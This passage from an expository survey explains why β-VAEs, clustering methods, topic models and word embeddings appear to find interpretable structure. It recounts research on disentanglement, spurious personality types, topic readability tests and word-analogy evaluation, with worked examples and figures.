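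Turning the axes by 45 degrees makes each coordinate mix the factors equally, so both columns have squared length (9 + 1)/2 = 5, and the lowest possible damage rises to 2√(5·5) = 10. Neither coordinate can take extra noise with little damage, because both now move the influential factor. An encoder that could output correlated noise would align that noise with the factors and bring the damage back down to 6, whatever the axes.

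In general, the two columns of the decoder's Jacobian span a parallelogram. Rotating the latent space changes the columns' lengths and the angle between them, but not the parallelogram's area. The product of the lengths is at least the area, and equals it only when the columns are perpendicular. So the cost is lowest when the columns are perpendicular, and the same holds in higher dimensions. If the two scales are equal, the columns are perpendicular at every rotation. With two scales of 2, for example, the cost is always 8, so the noise does not favor any particular rotation.

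This is close to what PCA does, except that it happens separately around each image, within the small region the noise reaches. The proof analyzes the noise term with everything else held fixed, and establishes only that the columns should be locally orthogonal. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) later showed that in a simplified linear VAE the axes are exactly those of PCA.

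The most direct test is to remove the shortcut. When Rolínek and colleagues let a β-VAE output correlated noise, its score on a variant of the MIG fell from 0.33 to 0.12 on dSprites, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. The decoder's columns also became almost as far from orthogonal as those of a random decoder. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) ran a similar experiment with an even more flexible noise distribution, which should match the prior better and therefore raise the scores if the prior explained the success. The MIG fell from 0.23 to 0.06 on Shapes3D and from 0.11 to 0.04 on dSprites.

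### Images altered to defeat the VAE

If this account is right, β-VAE separates factors only where they happen to line up with the local principal components of the images. It should then be possible to build datasets that keep every factor but on which β-VAE fails to separate them. Zietlow and colleagues set out to do this.

They first trained β-VAEs with many random seeds and kept the one with the most disentangled code and the one with the most entangled code. They froze both encoders and kept feeding them the original images. A third network took the factor values of each image and produced a faint pattern to add to it. They trained this network to make the altered images easier for a decoder to rebuild from the entangled code and harder to rebuild from the disentangled one. Finally, they added the patterns to the whole dataset and trained new models from scratch.

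The pattern could change any pixel by at most 0.1 on dSprites and 0.175 on Shapes3D, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Each altered image still had its original factor values, and the factors remained independent. As a control, the researchers added random pixel noise of the same maximum size. The table gives the average MIG over ten seeds.

| Method | Shapes3D: original | Shapes3D: altered | Shapes3D: noise | dSprites: original | dSprites: altered | dSprites: noise |
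|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

FactorVAE and β-TCVAE add a penalty on dependence between coordinates. SlowVAE assumes that few factors change much from one frame of a sequence to the next. Permutation contrastive learning (PCL) trains a classifier, rather than a VAE, to distinguish genuine pairs of successive frames from shuffled pairs.

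On Shapes3D, the patterns lowered β-VAE's score almost to the plain autoencoder's 0.06, while random noise did no harm. On dSprites, noise alone lowered β-VAE's score by about 40 per cent, and it hurt FactorVAE more than the patterns did. The researchers explain that dSprites images vary so little that noise can hide the weaker factors, such as rotation. Retuning the regularisation restored some of the lost performance, but mainly in models left with too few active coordinates to represent every factor.

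PCL's scores barely changed, which suggests that the factors were still recoverable. PCL has the advantage of using the order of the frames, but SlowVAE uses it too and has a proof of identifiability, and its score still fell from 0.53 to 0.13. SlowVAE's success on the original images evidently depended more on the noise mechanism than on the assumption in its proof.

The researchers built these datasets adversarially, using the true factors to choose the two starting models and then optimising the patterns against the VAE. The experiment therefore shows that β-VAE's success on the standard images comes from accidental alignment. It can't show how often natural images are misaligned in this way, and Zietlow and colleagues leave that question open.

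### Orthogonality as a condition on the world

Simon and colleagues turn the accident into an assumption by proposing that a factor is something that changes the image in a direction perpendicular to the effects of all other factors. In a picture of a room, repainting the wall and repainting the floor alter different pixels, so their effects are perpendicular. This requirement, called *functional orthogonality*, concerns how factors change the image, not how often they occur together. Hair length and gender, for example, are correlated but could still have separate effects on a photograph.

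Orthogonality alone doesn't determine a unique set of factors. The position of a ball on a rectangular field can be described by x and y, or by distance and direction from the centre, and the coordinates in each pair have perpendicular effects. One way to choose between the pairs is to require that every combination of values can occur. Any x can occur with any y, but the largest distances occur only in the directions of the corners, so this requirement selects x and y.

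The theorem states that the factors are then identifiable, up to their order and a rescaling of each one, even if they are correlated. It also needs a technical condition, roughly that varying several factors together has no effect that wouldn't appear when varying them one at a time. A second version replaces the requirement about combinations with the requirement that the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, as in linear ICA.

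To test this, the researchers trained 720 normalising flows, which are invertible networks that model a probability distribution. The data came from artificial renderers whose factors had perpendicular effects. Flows trained without an orthogonality penalty fitted the data well but failed to recover the factors. Flows trained with the penalty often recovered them almost perfectly, whether or not the factors were independent. This supports the theorem, but only on data built to satisfy its assumptions.

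The two theorems are compatible, although Simon and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the impossibility claims. The entangled coordinates f(z) still exist for their renderers, but a renderer that used those coordinates would have effects that are not perpendicular, so the new assumption excludes it. The impossibility theorem implies that this kind of restriction on models and data is necessary.

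### A plain autoencoder followed by ICA

Nelson and colleagues recover the factors without the VAE's noise. They train a plain autoencoder, whose code can have any rotation, and then run linear ICA on the code to find the axes. They vary only weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages the decoder from distorting distances.

Their theorem assumes that the true renderer also roughly preserves distances, so that equal steps in the factors produce about equal changes in the image. For example, when a white square slides across a black background, each small step turns a strip of pixels white on one side and an equal strip black on the other, wherever the square is. If the renderer and the decoder both preserve distances and reconstruction is perfect, the learned code differs from the true factors by little more than a rotation. ICA can find that rotation when the factors are independent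 and non-Gaussian.

On Shapes3D, ICA raised the autoencoder's modularity, the degree to which each coordinate encodes only one factor, from 0.34 to 0.79, compared with 0.59 for β-VAE. Averaged over four benchmarks, the autoencoder with ICA scored 0.65 and β-VAE scored 0.59. The advantage disappeared on MPI3D, a set of photographs of a real robot arm (0.44 against 0.45), and β-VAE was better on average at confining each factor to one coordinate. The β-VAE figures come from an earlier paper, and both papers used labels to select the best models. So the result shows that the recipe *can* find the factors, but not how to recognise a good run without labels.

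The researchers also tried the second step on a large autoencoder for microscope images of cells, where nobody knows the true factors. They tested how well a classifier could detect that a gene had been disrupted on experimental plates it had not seen in training. After whitening, the ICA rotation slightly improved detection for all six genes, while a random rotation made it worse for five. The random rotation is a useful control because any benefit from whitening alone would also appear with it.

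### Which assumption the altered images break

Zietlow and colleagues did not measure the angles between the factors' effects, and their work predates both of these theorems, so any answer is an inference. The altered datasets change the renderer but keep the same factor values in the same combinations, so the factors are still independent and every combination still occurs.

A faint pattern can matter because the effect of the VAE's noise depends on slopes. If a pixel's brightness includes the term 0.1 sin(50w), where w is a factor, the term never exceeds 0.1 in size, but its slope reaches 5. Adding such a pattern can therefore change the Jacobian a great deal while hardly changing the image.

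When two factors have similar scales, even a small change in slope can turn the axes that minimize the noise penalty. Suppose two perpendicular factors each have a scale of 2, and we add a pattern that grows with their sum at a slope of 0.5, in a direction perpendicular to both. Along the original axes, the squared lengths are both 4.25 and the penalty is 8.5. Along axes at 45 degrees, the squared lengths are 4.5 and 4, and the penalty is 2√(4.5·4) ≈ 8.49. The axes with the lowest penalty have therefore turned by 45 degrees, although the factors' effects are still 87 degrees apart. With scales of 3 and 1, the same pattern would turn those axes by less than 2 degrees.

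Exact orthogonality is therefore the assumption most likely to fail, and β-VAE is most vulnerable where the factors' scales are nearly equal. These near-ties may also explain some of the variation between random seeds, which Zietlow and colleagues take as a sign that several orientations compete.

The same toy example suggests that an autoencoder followed by ICA could still recover the factors. The pattern stretches distances by at most 6 per cent, so the code should still be close to a rotation of the factors. ICA would then find the axes from the factors' independence, which the pattern doesn't affect. Steeper patterns would distort distances more and could make this method fail too. Running it on the altered Shapes3D images would show whether it works there.

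Simon and colleagues describe orthogonality as a criterion for what counts as a factor, not as a property to check in each dataset. If the patterns in the altered images have made the effects of wall colour and object size overlap, those two are no longer separate factors by this criterion, although anyone looking at the pictures would still name them.

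## Clustering: personality types and topic models

A β-VAE gives each image a position on several continuous scales. Clustering methods instead divide a collection into groups, which people tend to interpret as kinds, such as kinds of customer or patient. Psychologists have used these methods to look for personality types. Topic models, which are closely related, find groups of words in large collections of text. The groups are usually easy to name, but clustering methods can return groups even when the data contain none.

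### How k-means and Gaussian mixtures form groups

In *k-means*, the analyst chooses a number k, and the program looks for k centres c₁, …, cₖ that minimise

Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − cⱼ‖²,

the sum of squared distances from each item to its nearest centre. The program starts from random centres and alternates between two steps. It assigns every item to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the mean of its items. Neither step can increase the sum, so the program eventually settles, though different starts can lead to different results. Only the distance to the centre counts, so k-means works best when the clusters are round and similar in size, and it tends to cut a long, thin group into pieces.

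A *Gaussian mixture* describes the data as a weighted sum of k bell-shaped clouds:

p(x) = Σⱼ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Σⱼ)

Each component j has a weight πⱼ, a centre μⱼ and a covariance matrix Σⱼ, which sets its width and tilt. Fitting also alternates between computing the probability that each item came from each component and using these probabilities to update the components. The components can overlap, differ in size and be elongated, but each must be Gaussian. If a real group is lopsided, the model may need several components to describe it, and an analyst who counts components will count that group several times.

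### Clusters in data that have none

Suppose people's scores on a single trait follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so there are no groups. For k-means with k = 2, the best boundary is at 0, and each centre is at the mean of its half of the curve, ±√(2/π) ≈ ±0.80. The average squared distance to the nearest centre is 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36, so the two clusters "explain" 64 per cent of the variance.

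That is weak evidence for two types, because k-means explains only slightly more of the variance when there really are two groups. Suppose the groups are equal in size, with means of ±0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, which again gives a total variance of 1. The curve now has two peaks with a visible dip between them, and k-means explains 72 per cent. Collecting more data from the single bell curve wouldn't reveal that it is one group either, because the centres would only settle closer to ±0.80.

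With two uncorrelated traits, the cloud is round and k-means can halve it along any diameter. Different samples then give different clusters, so the analyst at least has a warning. There is no such warning if the traits are correlated. At a correlation of 0.35, the cloud is longer along one diagonal and k-means cuts across that diagonal, with centres near (0.66, 0.66) and (−0.66, −0.66). Every large sample then yields the same two "types", people high on both traits and people low on both.

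An older typology, which researchers found in several countries, divides people into resilient, overcontrolled and undercontrolled types. These types may also be an artifact of clustering. Simulated people drawn from a single Gaussian distribution, with the correlations that real traits have, fall into much the same three types when the analyst requests three clusters.

*Clusters that are not there* (Toffalini, Gambarota and colleagues, 2024) measured how often such mistakes occur. Each row of the table is based on 100 simulated samples of 700 people, with four measurements per person. Each method used a standard rule to choose the number of clusters, from one to five. The skewed data, which have one tail longer than the other, had a modest skewness of 0.5.

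| Simulated population | What the figures count | Gaussian mixture | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group, skewed measurements | Samples with false clusters | 48% | 1% |
| One group, measurements correlated at 0.35 | Samples with false clusters | 5% | 100% |
| Two groups, half a standard deviation apart on each measurement | Samples with exactly two clusters | 1% | 16% |

Each method fails when the data violate its assumption. Larger samples make the mixture model's problem worse. With about 1,000 people or more, it almost always reported extra clusters in the skewed data. Both methods usually missed the two real groups, which differed by half a standard deviation, a plausible difference in psychology.

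Even the right number of clusters can be a coincidence. When Toffalini and colleagues simulated the same two groups with correlated measurements, k-means found two clusters in every sample. But it assigned people to clusters barely better than chance, scoring 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was splitting the data across the direction of the correlation, as it would have done with one group.

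An analyst also cannot safely check the assumptions after clustering. In another simulation, two variables correlated at 0.50 in a single group. K-means split the group in two, and the correlations within the halves were 0.00 and −0.02. The split itself removed the correlation, so these figures are not evidence that the variables are unrelated within the true groups.

A more sophisticated general rule would still have to favour some answers over others. In 2002 Jon Kleinberg proved that no clustering rule can meet all three of these natural requirements. *Scale invariance* means that multiplying all distances by the same number doesn't change the clusters. *Richness* means that every possible partition is the answer for some set of distances. *Consistency* means that the clusters stay the same if items within a cluster move closer together and items in different clusters move further apart.

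No clustering rule can satisfy richness, consistency and scale invariance together. Richness requires that some set of distances put every item in its own cluster. Consistency requires that the items stay separate if any of those distances increase. Any other set of distances can be multiplied by a number large enough that each exceeds its counterpart in the first set. The items must then be separate, and scale invariance implies that they were already separate before the multiplication. The rule therefore never groups anything, which contradicts richness. K-means with a fixed k violates richness because it can only return k clusters, and the analyst has to justify k in some other way.

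### Four personality types in 1.5 million people

Personality psychologists usually describe people by their scores on the "Big Five" traits: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Most treat these as continuous scales, but some have argued that people also fall into a few types. In 2018 Martin Gerlach and three colleagues at Northwestern University searched for such types in four sets of questionnaire answers, from more than 1.5 million people in all.

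The first dataset covered 145,388 people who had answered 300 questions. According to the code page, Amaral Lab's *Personality Types*, the team used factor analysis to reduce the answers to five trait scores, so that each person became a point in five-dimensional space. They then fitted Gaussian mixtures with different numbers of components and compared them by the *Bayesian information criterion*. In one common form, this is

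2 ln L − m ln n,

where L is the likelihood of the data under the model, m the number of parameters and n the number of people. The best value came at 13 components, as Ones and Wiernik (2019) recount in *On "New" Personality Types*.

The criterion penalises complexity, but only weakly in a sample this large. In five dimensions, a new component adds 21 parameters: 5 for its centre, 15 for its covariance matrix and 1 for its weight. With 145,388 people, the criterion favours the extra component if it raises the average log-likelihood per person by just 0.0009. With 700 people, the threshold would be about 0.1. A slight departure from a Gaussian shape can therefore justify another component in the large sample, so the 13 components do not necessarily correspond to 13 personality types.

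The researchers expected spurious clusters and built a null model to remove them. They randomised the data so that each trait kept its own distribution but had no relation to the other traits. For every component, they compared the density of people at its centre with the density at the same point in the randomised data. Only four of the 13 centres were significantly denser than in the randomised data.

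The team named these four types. "Average" people are within 0.6 standard deviations of the mean on every trait. "Role models" are low in neuroticism (−0.70) and high in conscientiousness (0.78), agreeableness (0.62) and extraversion (0.52). "Reserved" people are low in openness (−0.77) and neuroticism (−0.54). "Self-centred" people are high in extraversion (0.70) and low in openness (−0.75), agreeableness (−0.56) and conscientiousness (−0.44).

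Scientific American's *Big Data Gives the "Big 5" Personality Traits a Makeover* reported that the same four clusters emerged in the other three datasets. Ones and Wiernik, however, report that two types were relatively consistent across all four datasets and the other two appeared in only three. Even so, sampling noise is unlikely to explain clusters that recur in such large samples. But replication is weaker evidence against a bias that all the datasets share, such as skewed traits or a tendency to give flattering answers. The role model's profile is close to what someone who wanted to look good would report.

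### Whether crowded regions are types

Randomising the traits separately removes every relation between them, so a cluster can pass the test even if there are no types. Suppose two traits correlate at 0.3 and form a single Gaussian cloud. The density at the centre of the cloud is 1/√(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 1.05 times what it is after randomisation. At a point 0.7 standard deviations above the mean on both traits, it is 1.17 times as high. In a sample of 145,388 people, even the 5 per cent excess should be detectable. The middle of one ungrouped cloud could then pass the test as a "meaningful cluster" of average people.

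Ones and Wiernik accept that some combinations of traits are more common than others, but point out that correlations between the traits imply this. For example, more people are high in both conscientiousness and agreeableness than are high in one and low in the other. They deny that the clusters are types, because all four centres lie within one standard deviation of the mean on every trait and the clusters overlap heavily.

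Skew, like correlation, can produce false clusters. In a commentary on the 2018 study *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types*, Katahira, Kunisato and colleagues (2020) applied the study's procedure to skewed, single-peaked artificial data. The best mixture had seven components, and three of them passed the test.

This happens only when the traits are both skewed and dependent on each other. Skewness makes the mixture use extra components, because several Gaussians together can fit a lopsided distribution. But the randomised data have the same skewness in each trait, so skewness alone wouldn't make a component stand out from the null. The real scores were skewed, which can happen because a questionnaire offers a limited range of answers, and they appeared to be somewhat dependent. Factor analysis can create dependence by rotating non-Gaussian variables, just as rotating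 two independent coin tosses makes them dependent. Katahira and colleagues showed that skewness and dependence together could have contributed to the original result, but they did not measure how much, if at all, they did.

Jan-Philipp Freudenstein and colleagues had already argued in 2019 that the four types might be neither robust nor exhaustive. They reanalysed the first dataset and could assign only 42 per cent of respondents to one of the types. They advised practitioners to keep measuring personality on continuous scales, according to Ulm University's *New "Matters Arising" in Nature Human Behaviour*. In the artificial skewed data, 45.5 per cent of points belonged to one of the three false clusters, and Katahira and colleagues offer skewness as a natural explanation for the 42 per cent figure. But a continuous population with a few real crowded spots would also leave many people unassigned,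 so the similarity between the two percentages is only weak evidence for skewness.

The Northwestern team answered both critiques. In *Reply to: Four personality types may be neither robust nor exhaustive* (2019), they share the concern about using the types in assessment prematurely, but maintain that the computational findings are valid. In *Reply to Katahira et al.* (2019), which responds to a preprint of the commentary by Katahira's group, Gerlach, Revelle and Amaral agree that skewness can produce false clusters, but argue that it can't account for all the crowding in the real data.

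To show this, they divided the five-dimensional space into 32 regions by whether a person was above or below average on each trait. They then counted the people in each region and compared the counts with those for simulated people, whose traits had the same skewed distributions but were independent. Three of the types each fall clearly into one region (the average type doesn't), and all three regions were among the five most overpopulated.

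This rules out skewness in otherwise independent traits as the explanation. But Katahira's mechanism requires both skewness and dependence between traits, and the simulated people had only skewness. A stronger null model would keep both and still have a single peak.

In the same reply, the team fitted a seven-component mixture to Katahira's artificial cloud, then generated new data from the mixture. The two datasets, each with 145,388 points, looked almost identical, and a statistical test barely distinguished them (p = 0.012). The team argues that the two models may be indistinguishable in practice. If so, a mixture's good fit cannot show that its components correspond to groups of people.

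By this stage the two sides disagreed more about the word "type" than about the data. Gerlach and colleagues write that they never claimed everyone belongs to a type, and that types don't replace traits. William Revelle, the psychologist on the team, called the clusters "lumps in the batter" and told Scientific American that they resemble large cities. Many people live in New York or Chicago, but most of the country lives elsewhere. The randomised null supports the modest claim that some combinations of traits are more common than they would be if traits were independent, but it doesn't support headlines about four kinds of people.

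### How topic models learn lists of words

A topic model looks for themes in a collection of documents, using only the number of times each word appears in each document. A *topic* is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and each document is a blend of topics. The probability of word w in document d is

p(w | d) = Σₖ θ_dk β_kw,

where θ_dk is the share of topic k in the document and β_kw is the probability of the word in that topic. Training looks for shares and topics that make the observed word counts probable. People then read the most probable words in a topic and give it a name. In a model trained on the *New York Times*, for instance, one topic began with "play, film, movie, theater".

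The lists often make sense even though this objective doesn't refer to meaning. Suppose one document uses only the words "goal" and "referee", in equal amounts, and another uses only "loan" and "bank", also in equal amounts. If the two topics are {goal, referee} and {loan, bank}, each document needs only one topic, and each of its words has probability 1/2. If the topics are {goal, loan} and {referee, bank}, each document needs both, and the probability of each word drops to 1/4, which makes a 100-word document 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable. Training therefore puts words that occur in the same documents into the same topic, and those words tend to be related because writers usually stick to a subject.

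The objective is less able to pick out the pure topics when every document mixes them. Suppose every article is between 30 and 70 per cent sport, and the rest is finance. We could replace the sport and finance topics with two blends, one 70 per cent sport and the other 30 per cent, and still write every article as a combination of the two with exactly the same word probabilities. As with a rotated autoencoder, the fit is equally good, but the units are harder to name. Favouring the pure topics would require an additional assumption, such as a preference for documents with few topics.

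### Testing whether people can read the topics

For years, researchers who proposed topic models printed a few good-looking topics and reported how well the model predicted unseen documents. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues tested readability directly in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), with a task called *word intrusion*. They took a topic's five most probable words and added an intruder, a word improbable in that topic but probable in another. They shuffled the six words and asked people which one didn't belong. In the list "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", almost everyone chooses "apple". If a topic is incoherent, people have to guess, and they find the intruder about one time in six.

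The study compared three models, each at 50, 100 and 150 topics, trained on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) makes no assumption about each topic's share of a document. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) assumes that these shares follow a particular distribution, in which they are nearly independent. The correlated topic model (CTM) allows for topics that tend to appear together. Eight paid online workers judged each list.

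CTM usually predicted unseen documents best. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to words was about 4 per cent higher than LDA's. But people found the intruders in CTM's topics least often, and LDA did best on this test in most cases. Better prediction often went with less readable topics.

The test itself may partly explain CTM's poor result. Chang and colleagues note that when two topics are closely related, an intruder taken from one may fit reasonably well in the other. CTM is designed to find related topics, so its intruders may have been harder to spot even where its topics made sense. The ranking of the models is therefore less certain than the finding that predictive accuracy can't replace a test of readability.

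Word intrusion also doesn't test whether a topic describes the documents. A list of farm animals is coherent to anyone who knows English, even if the model assigns that topic to articles about banking. The researchers therefore added a second task, *topic intrusion*. People saw the title and opening sentences of an article with four topics, the three to which the model gave the highest probability for that article and one to which it gave a low probability, and had to find the odd one out. This comes closer to testing how well the model describes the text. But agreement with readers doesn't show that the model found the only reasonable division into topics, or that another training run would find the same one.

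Preparing the text also helps the topics look meaningful. Before training, the researchers removed very common function words, words that appeared in fewer than five documents, and all proper nouns. They removed proper nouns because early participants needed too much encyclopaedic knowledge to do the task. These choices are sensible, but the readability the researchers measured depends on both the model and the cleaned text.

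### Automated coherence scores

Human tests are slow and cost money, so researchers turned to automated *coherence* scores, which check how often a topic's top words occur together in a reference collection. A common version averages the following quantity over pairs of words:

ln[p(w₁, w₂) / (p(w₁) p(w₂))] / (−ln p(w₁, w₂))

Here p(w₁) is the probability that a passage contains the first word, and p(w₁, w₂) is the probability that it contains both. If each word appears in 1 per cent of passages and the two are independent, they appear together in 0.01 per cent and the score is 0. If they appear together in 0.5 per cent, the score is 0.74. If they always appear together, the score is 1.

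Researchers developed these scores for classical models such as LDA, then used them as evidence that newer neural models were better. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, point out that nobody had validated the scores against human judgements of neural topics. They compared one classical model with two neural ones on two datasets, using word intrusion and direct ratings of topic quality. One model came out best on the automated scores, but the human judgements showed no such winner.

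That result undermines claims of progress that rest only on coherence, but it doesn't show that neural topics are worse. The scores may still be useful for spotting a list of unrelated words. But coherence is a proxy for human judgement, and a proxy that works for one family of models may not rank a different family correctly. The same problem arises when language models score the units of sparse autoencoders.

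Hoyle and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies and found that the setup of automated benchmarks varied widely between them. Two published coherence scores may therefore not be comparable, even when both papers use the same name for the measure.

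## Word embeddings and analogy by vector arithmetic

Word embeddings learn from words that occur within a few places of each other, a narrower context than the whole documents that topic models use. They represent each word as a vector of a few hundred numbers. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that arithmetic on these vectors could complete analogies. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector near "queen". This was surprising because nobody had trained the vectors on analogies.

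### What the training rewards

Word2vec, the best-known program of this kind, slides a window along a text. Its most common version learns to distinguish a word's real neighbours from random words. Each word i has two vectors, wᵢ for when it is at the centre of the window and cᵢ for when it is a neighbour. Each real pair of a centre word i and a neighbour j adds −log σ(wᵢ·cⱼ) to the loss, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The program also draws k random words for each real pair, and each random word r adds −log σ(−wᵢ·cᵣ).

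If the program draws random words in proportion to their frequency, the terms for one pair of words average

−P(i, j) log σ(x) − k P(i)P(j) log σ(−x),

where x = wᵢ·cⱼ and P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words together. Setting the slope to zero gives the best value of x:

x = log [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))] − log k.

The first logarithm is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which topic coherence scores also use in a rescaled form. If "ski" and "December" appear together twice as often as chance would predict, their PMI is log 2 = 0.69. GloVe, a competing program, gets nearly the same result more directly by fitting wᵢ·cⱼ, plus a constant for each word, to the logarithm of the number of times the two words occur together.

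The PMI values for all pairs of words form a table with a row and a column for every word. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg pointed out in 2014 that finding vectors whose dot products reproduce this table is a matrix factorisation. Vectors with a few hundred dimensions can't exactly reproduce a table with tens of thousands of rows, so training keeps the table's strongest patterns. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026), the learned vectors are approximately the leading eigenvectors of a matrix very close to the PMI table, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

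Both losses are sums over pairs of words, and no term compares four words. Rotating all the vectors together changes no dot product, so the losses don't determine the axes, and individual coordinates are as arbitrary as those of a plain autoencoder. Analogies still hold after a rotation because the vectors for "king", "man", "woman" and "queen" all rotate together. People interpret *offsets* here, which are differences between two vectors, such as "queen" minus "king".

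### Why attributes become directions

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains the parallel offsets with a simple model of text. In the model, each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not, and each attribute affects co-occurrence separately. In the symmetric version, attribute k multiplies the co-occurrence rate expected by chance by 1 + sₖ if two words agree on it and by 1 − sₖ if they differ, where the strength sₖ lies between 0 and 1.

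Take four words and two attributes, royalty with strength 0.6 and gender with strength 0.2 (the strengths are invented).

| Pair | Co-occurrence relative to chance | Logarithm (PMI) |
|---|---|---|
| man, man | 1.6 × 1.2 = 1.92 | 0.65 |
| man, woman | 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 | 0.25 |
| man, king | 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48 | −0.73 |
| man, queen | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | −1.14 |

The other rows of the 4×4 table contain the same four numbers in a different order. With the words in the order man, woman, king, queen, the royalty pattern (−1, −1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector of the logarithms. Multiplying it by the first row gives −0.65 − 0.25 − 0.73 − 1.14 = −2.77, so its eigenvalue is 2.77. The gender pattern (−1, 1, −1, 1) is another, with eigenvalue 0.81. A third is constant across the words and cancels out of any analogy, and the fourth has eigenvalue zero. After scaling, the vectors are

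man = (−0.83, −0.45)
woman = (−0.83, 0.45)
king = (0.83, −0.45)
queen = (0.83, 0.45)

and king − man + woman = (0.83, 0.45), which is exactly "queen". The logarithm turned a product of attribute effects into a sum, and so each attribute got a direction of its own.

The paper set out to explain four earlier observations, and the toy example shows how two of them arise. One is that analogies improve as an embedding gains dimensions, then level off. With only the royalty coordinate, "king" and "queen" are the same point, so the analogy can't work until the gender coordinate is added. The other is that analogies work better with logarithms than with raw ratios. The raw table has an additional eigenvector for the product of the two attributes, on which "man" and "queen" have the value 0.35 and the other two words −0.35. On this coordinate, king − man + woman is −1.04, far from the 0.35 of "queen",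 and when all the coordinates are included the nearest word is "king". A third observation is that the leading eigenvectors of real co-occurrence tables separate broad aspects of meaning, as they do in the model.

With twelve attributes, analogies in the model still worked well after Korchinski and colleagues deleted 85 per cent of the possible words and added noise. But the model assumes that attributes contribute separately, and parallel offsets follow almost immediately from that assumption, so the mathematics can't show that real text behaves this way. Words with several meanings, such as "bank", complicate the model.

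### Removing every example of the relation

Word analogies still work, though less accurately, when no sentence in the training text contains both related words. In *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) tested each relation separately by removing every sentence that contained both words of a known pair, such as "Lisbon" and "Portugal", and retraining word2vec. Average accuracy on six semantic relations fell from 51.9 to 43.7 per cent. Accuracy on family relations, which include king and queen, fell only from 91.1 to 85.0 per cent, but accuracy on world capitals fell from 49.4 to 31.3 per cent. When they removed every sentence containing *any* two words from the relation's vocabulary, accuracy on family relations was still 69.8 per cent.

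In the attribute model, ten binary attributes give 1,024 possible words, and each word has one partner that differs only in gender. Deleting those pairs changes one of the 1,024 entries in each row, which barely moves the leading eigenvectors. In ordinary text, "king" would still occur near "he" and "queen" near "she" after such a deletion. When Korchinski and colleagues deleted the corresponding entries from a Wikipedia table, accuracy hardly fell.

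### The barred query words

The usual evidence for these offsets is accuracy on a list of 19,544 questions from Mikolov's group. For a question "a is to a* as b is to what?", the program computes b + a* − a and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors). Standard implementations exclude a, a* and b from the search. This seems harmless, since a person completing "man is to king as woman is to…" wouldn't say "king" either.

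Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, let the program answer "a is to a* as b is to what?" with any word, including those in the question. It returned b in 93 per cent of cases and a* in another 5 per cent. His null model, which ignores the analogy and returns b's nearest neighbour, got 70 per cent of the plurals right, because the closest word to a singular noun such as "banana" is usually its plural. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still got 45 per cent right. The offset does help, since the standard method scored 60 per cent across all categories and the nearest neighbour 24. But reversing the questions, which should make no difference if the offset is consistent, lowered accuracy on common capitals from 90 to 53 per cent.

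Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found the same thing on a harder set with 40 relations. When they allowed the query words, the program usually returned b. With those words barred, it did best when the right answer was already close to b. They also tried ten verb pairs such as "tell" and "retell" as models for turning "marry" into "remarry". Only "apply" and "reapply" worked. Others gave "fiancée", "eloped" or "marries". (This dependence on closeness also muddies the removal experiment, because Chiang and colleagues kept the query words barred. Some of the loss on capitals may mean only that countries and their capitals were no longer such close neighbours.)

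Rogers and colleagues thought that the offsets were simply too small to carry b to another word. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, disagree. They found that offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves, and that the trouble is their direction. Their algebra leads to a simple threshold. Suppose all vectors have length 1, and both pairs have the same cosine c between their two words. The right answer b* beats b only if

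(a* − a)·(b* − b) > 1 − c.

Each offset has squared length 2(1 − c), so the cosine between the two offsets must exceed ½, which means they must point within 60 degrees of each other. In the word2vec vectors that Fournier and colleagues tested, the average cosine was 0.30, or about 73 degrees, for inflections such as plurals, and lower for every other type of relation. Real offsets are partly aligned on average, but not enough for the arithmetic to work as claimed.

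### What this did to claims about bias

Researchers had also used analogies to expose stereotypes. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) had people sort analogies into stereotypes and appropriate ones. The rule against returning an input word does real harm here, because that word may be the unbiased answer.

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, removed the rule against returning a word from the query and reran the famous queries on standard vectors trained on Google News. "He is to doctor as she is to…" had given "nurse" and now gave "doctor". The query that had given "homemaker" now gave "computer programmer". Overall accuracy on Mikolov's questions fell from 74 to 21 per cent.

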